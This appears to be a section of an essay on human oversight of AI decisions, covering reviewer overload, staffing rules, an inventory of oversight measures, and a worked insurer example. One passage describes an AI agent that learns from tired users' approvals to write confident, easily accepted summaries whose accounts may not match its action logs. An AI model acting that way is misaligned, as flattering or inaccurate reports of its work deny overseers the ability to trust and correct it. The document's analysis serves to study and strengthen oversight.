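A reviewer who receives 200 cases but can properly check only 60 needs a way to pass on the other 140. Under American flight rules, pilots have to confirm that they are fit to fly, and an airline may not assign a pilot who reports being too tired. A reviewer could have a similar right to declare the queue too long, and the software would then hold the remaining decisions. A manager would have to find more staff, accept a delay, or release the cases under the manager's own name and mark them as unreviewed.

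The right to stop works only if reviewers are not penalised for using it, which the EDPS also recommends. Even then, delays can hurt the people waiting for decisions, and some reviewers may stop too readily. The employer could limit both problems by releasing harmless approvals automatically and checking a sample of the cases that reviewers hold back. It is unclear whether the right to stop raises detection rates, but it would at least make the overload visible.

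Making the employer answer for caseload and staffing gives it a reason to prevent overload. Under nurse staffing ratios, the hospital breaks the rule when a ward is short-staffed, however hard the nurses work. An AI regulator could require employers to report how many cases each reviewer handles, how much time they have for each, and the share of planted errors they catch. Employers would have to pay for staff and testing, and they could meet a required ratio by hiring people who don't understand the cases. The reporting requirement would therefore work best alongside Green's proposal that agencies prove their oversight works before using an algorithm.

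### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's inventory

Mitchell and colleagues group many of these measures into six categories, some for the developers of AI agents and others for the organisations that use them. The last column below is an assessment of the main drawback.

| Category | Examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record a view before seeing the AI's; ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind | Slower work, and mixed results in experiments |
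| Decision design | Require approval only where human judgement matters; show related changes together; automate simple checks | Errors in whatever nobody looks at |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant errors; check whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise | Surveillance and gaming |
| Training and exercises | Work regularly without AI; learn to recognise fading attention | Time away from the queue |
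| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | More staff |
| Role design | Choose qualified reviewers with no stake in approval; remove output targets | Higher pay, and less control over speed |

The inventory also includes a risk that affects the AI itself. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, approvals from tired users can teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to accept. The inventory proposes tracking whether an agent's style changes as its users tire, and comparing the agent's account of its work with the log of its actions. The inventory draws on earlier research and includes some new ideas, but nobody has tested it as a package. It recommends using several measures together, partly because planted errors, breaks and audits still work when a reviewer is too tired to notice a problem.

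They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Adapting may be harder for these reasons, but people could still manage it over several years.

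*AI Watchdog* partly accepts the objection that better tools will restore scrutiny, but points out that no interface can fix a shift that is too long. Explanations can also mislead. The paper cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. A tool that makes checking easier is therefore more promising than one that only provides more information.

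They answer the objection that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has shown AI to be that reliable and that current rules require oversight now. They add that users' ratings are a poor guide for training because people like fluent and agreeable answers. This is a good reply to anyone who would abolish oversight altogether, but it is less convincing against replacing a particular human check with something that works better, as Anthropic did with most of Claude Code's approval prompts.

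### Removing a review that cannot work

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that organisations should decide what oversight has to achieve before deciding who should do it. Machines should do the work if they are faster, cheaper, more reliable and more precise than people, and the two should share it if neither is better on every measure. Banks, for example, could automate low-priority money-laundering alerts so that staff can focus on serious ones. On this view, accountability doesn't require a human decision in every case. When a lift injures someone, the manufacturer or the maintenance company may be responsible, even though nobody approved that journey.

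Engineers understand how lifts fail and can test for those failures. An employer that wants to rely on automation needs similar evidence about its AI, including how often the automated check misses an error.

Suppose an insurer's AI makes 200 decisions a day, ten of which are wrongful refusals, and one reviewer has seven hours to check them. A quick look at every case catches 20% of the errors. A careful check of only the 60 riskiest cases, which contain 70% of the errors, catches 90% of those, or 63% of the total. If the insurer openly lets the AI decide alone, the reviewer handles appeals instead and corrects every wrongful refusal that a patient challenges.

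| What the reviewer does | Wrongful refusals corrected per day |
|---|---|
| Looks quickly at all 200 cases | 2 |
| Carefully checks the riskiest 60 | about 6 |
| Handles appeals, if half of the affected patients appeal | 5 |
| Handles appeals, if 5% of them appeal | one every two days |

Selective review does best here. Open automation beats the quick look only if more than a fifth of the affected patients appeal, and one Cigna document estimated that 5% would appeal its denials. An appeal also corrects a mistake only after the patient has been refused. But open automation is more honest, because patients know that nobody has checked the decision and that they may need to challenge it. An insurer could improve the result by automating only approvals, or by making an appeal as easy as replying to a message.

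If these options still leave too many serious errors, the remaining choice is not to deploy the system. People would then make the decisions, more slowly and with mistakes of their own. In the insurer's case, making all 200 decisions by hand at seven minutes each would take four people instead of one. The extra staff are easier to justify when a mistake could leave someone without urgent treatment than when it would delay a small refund.
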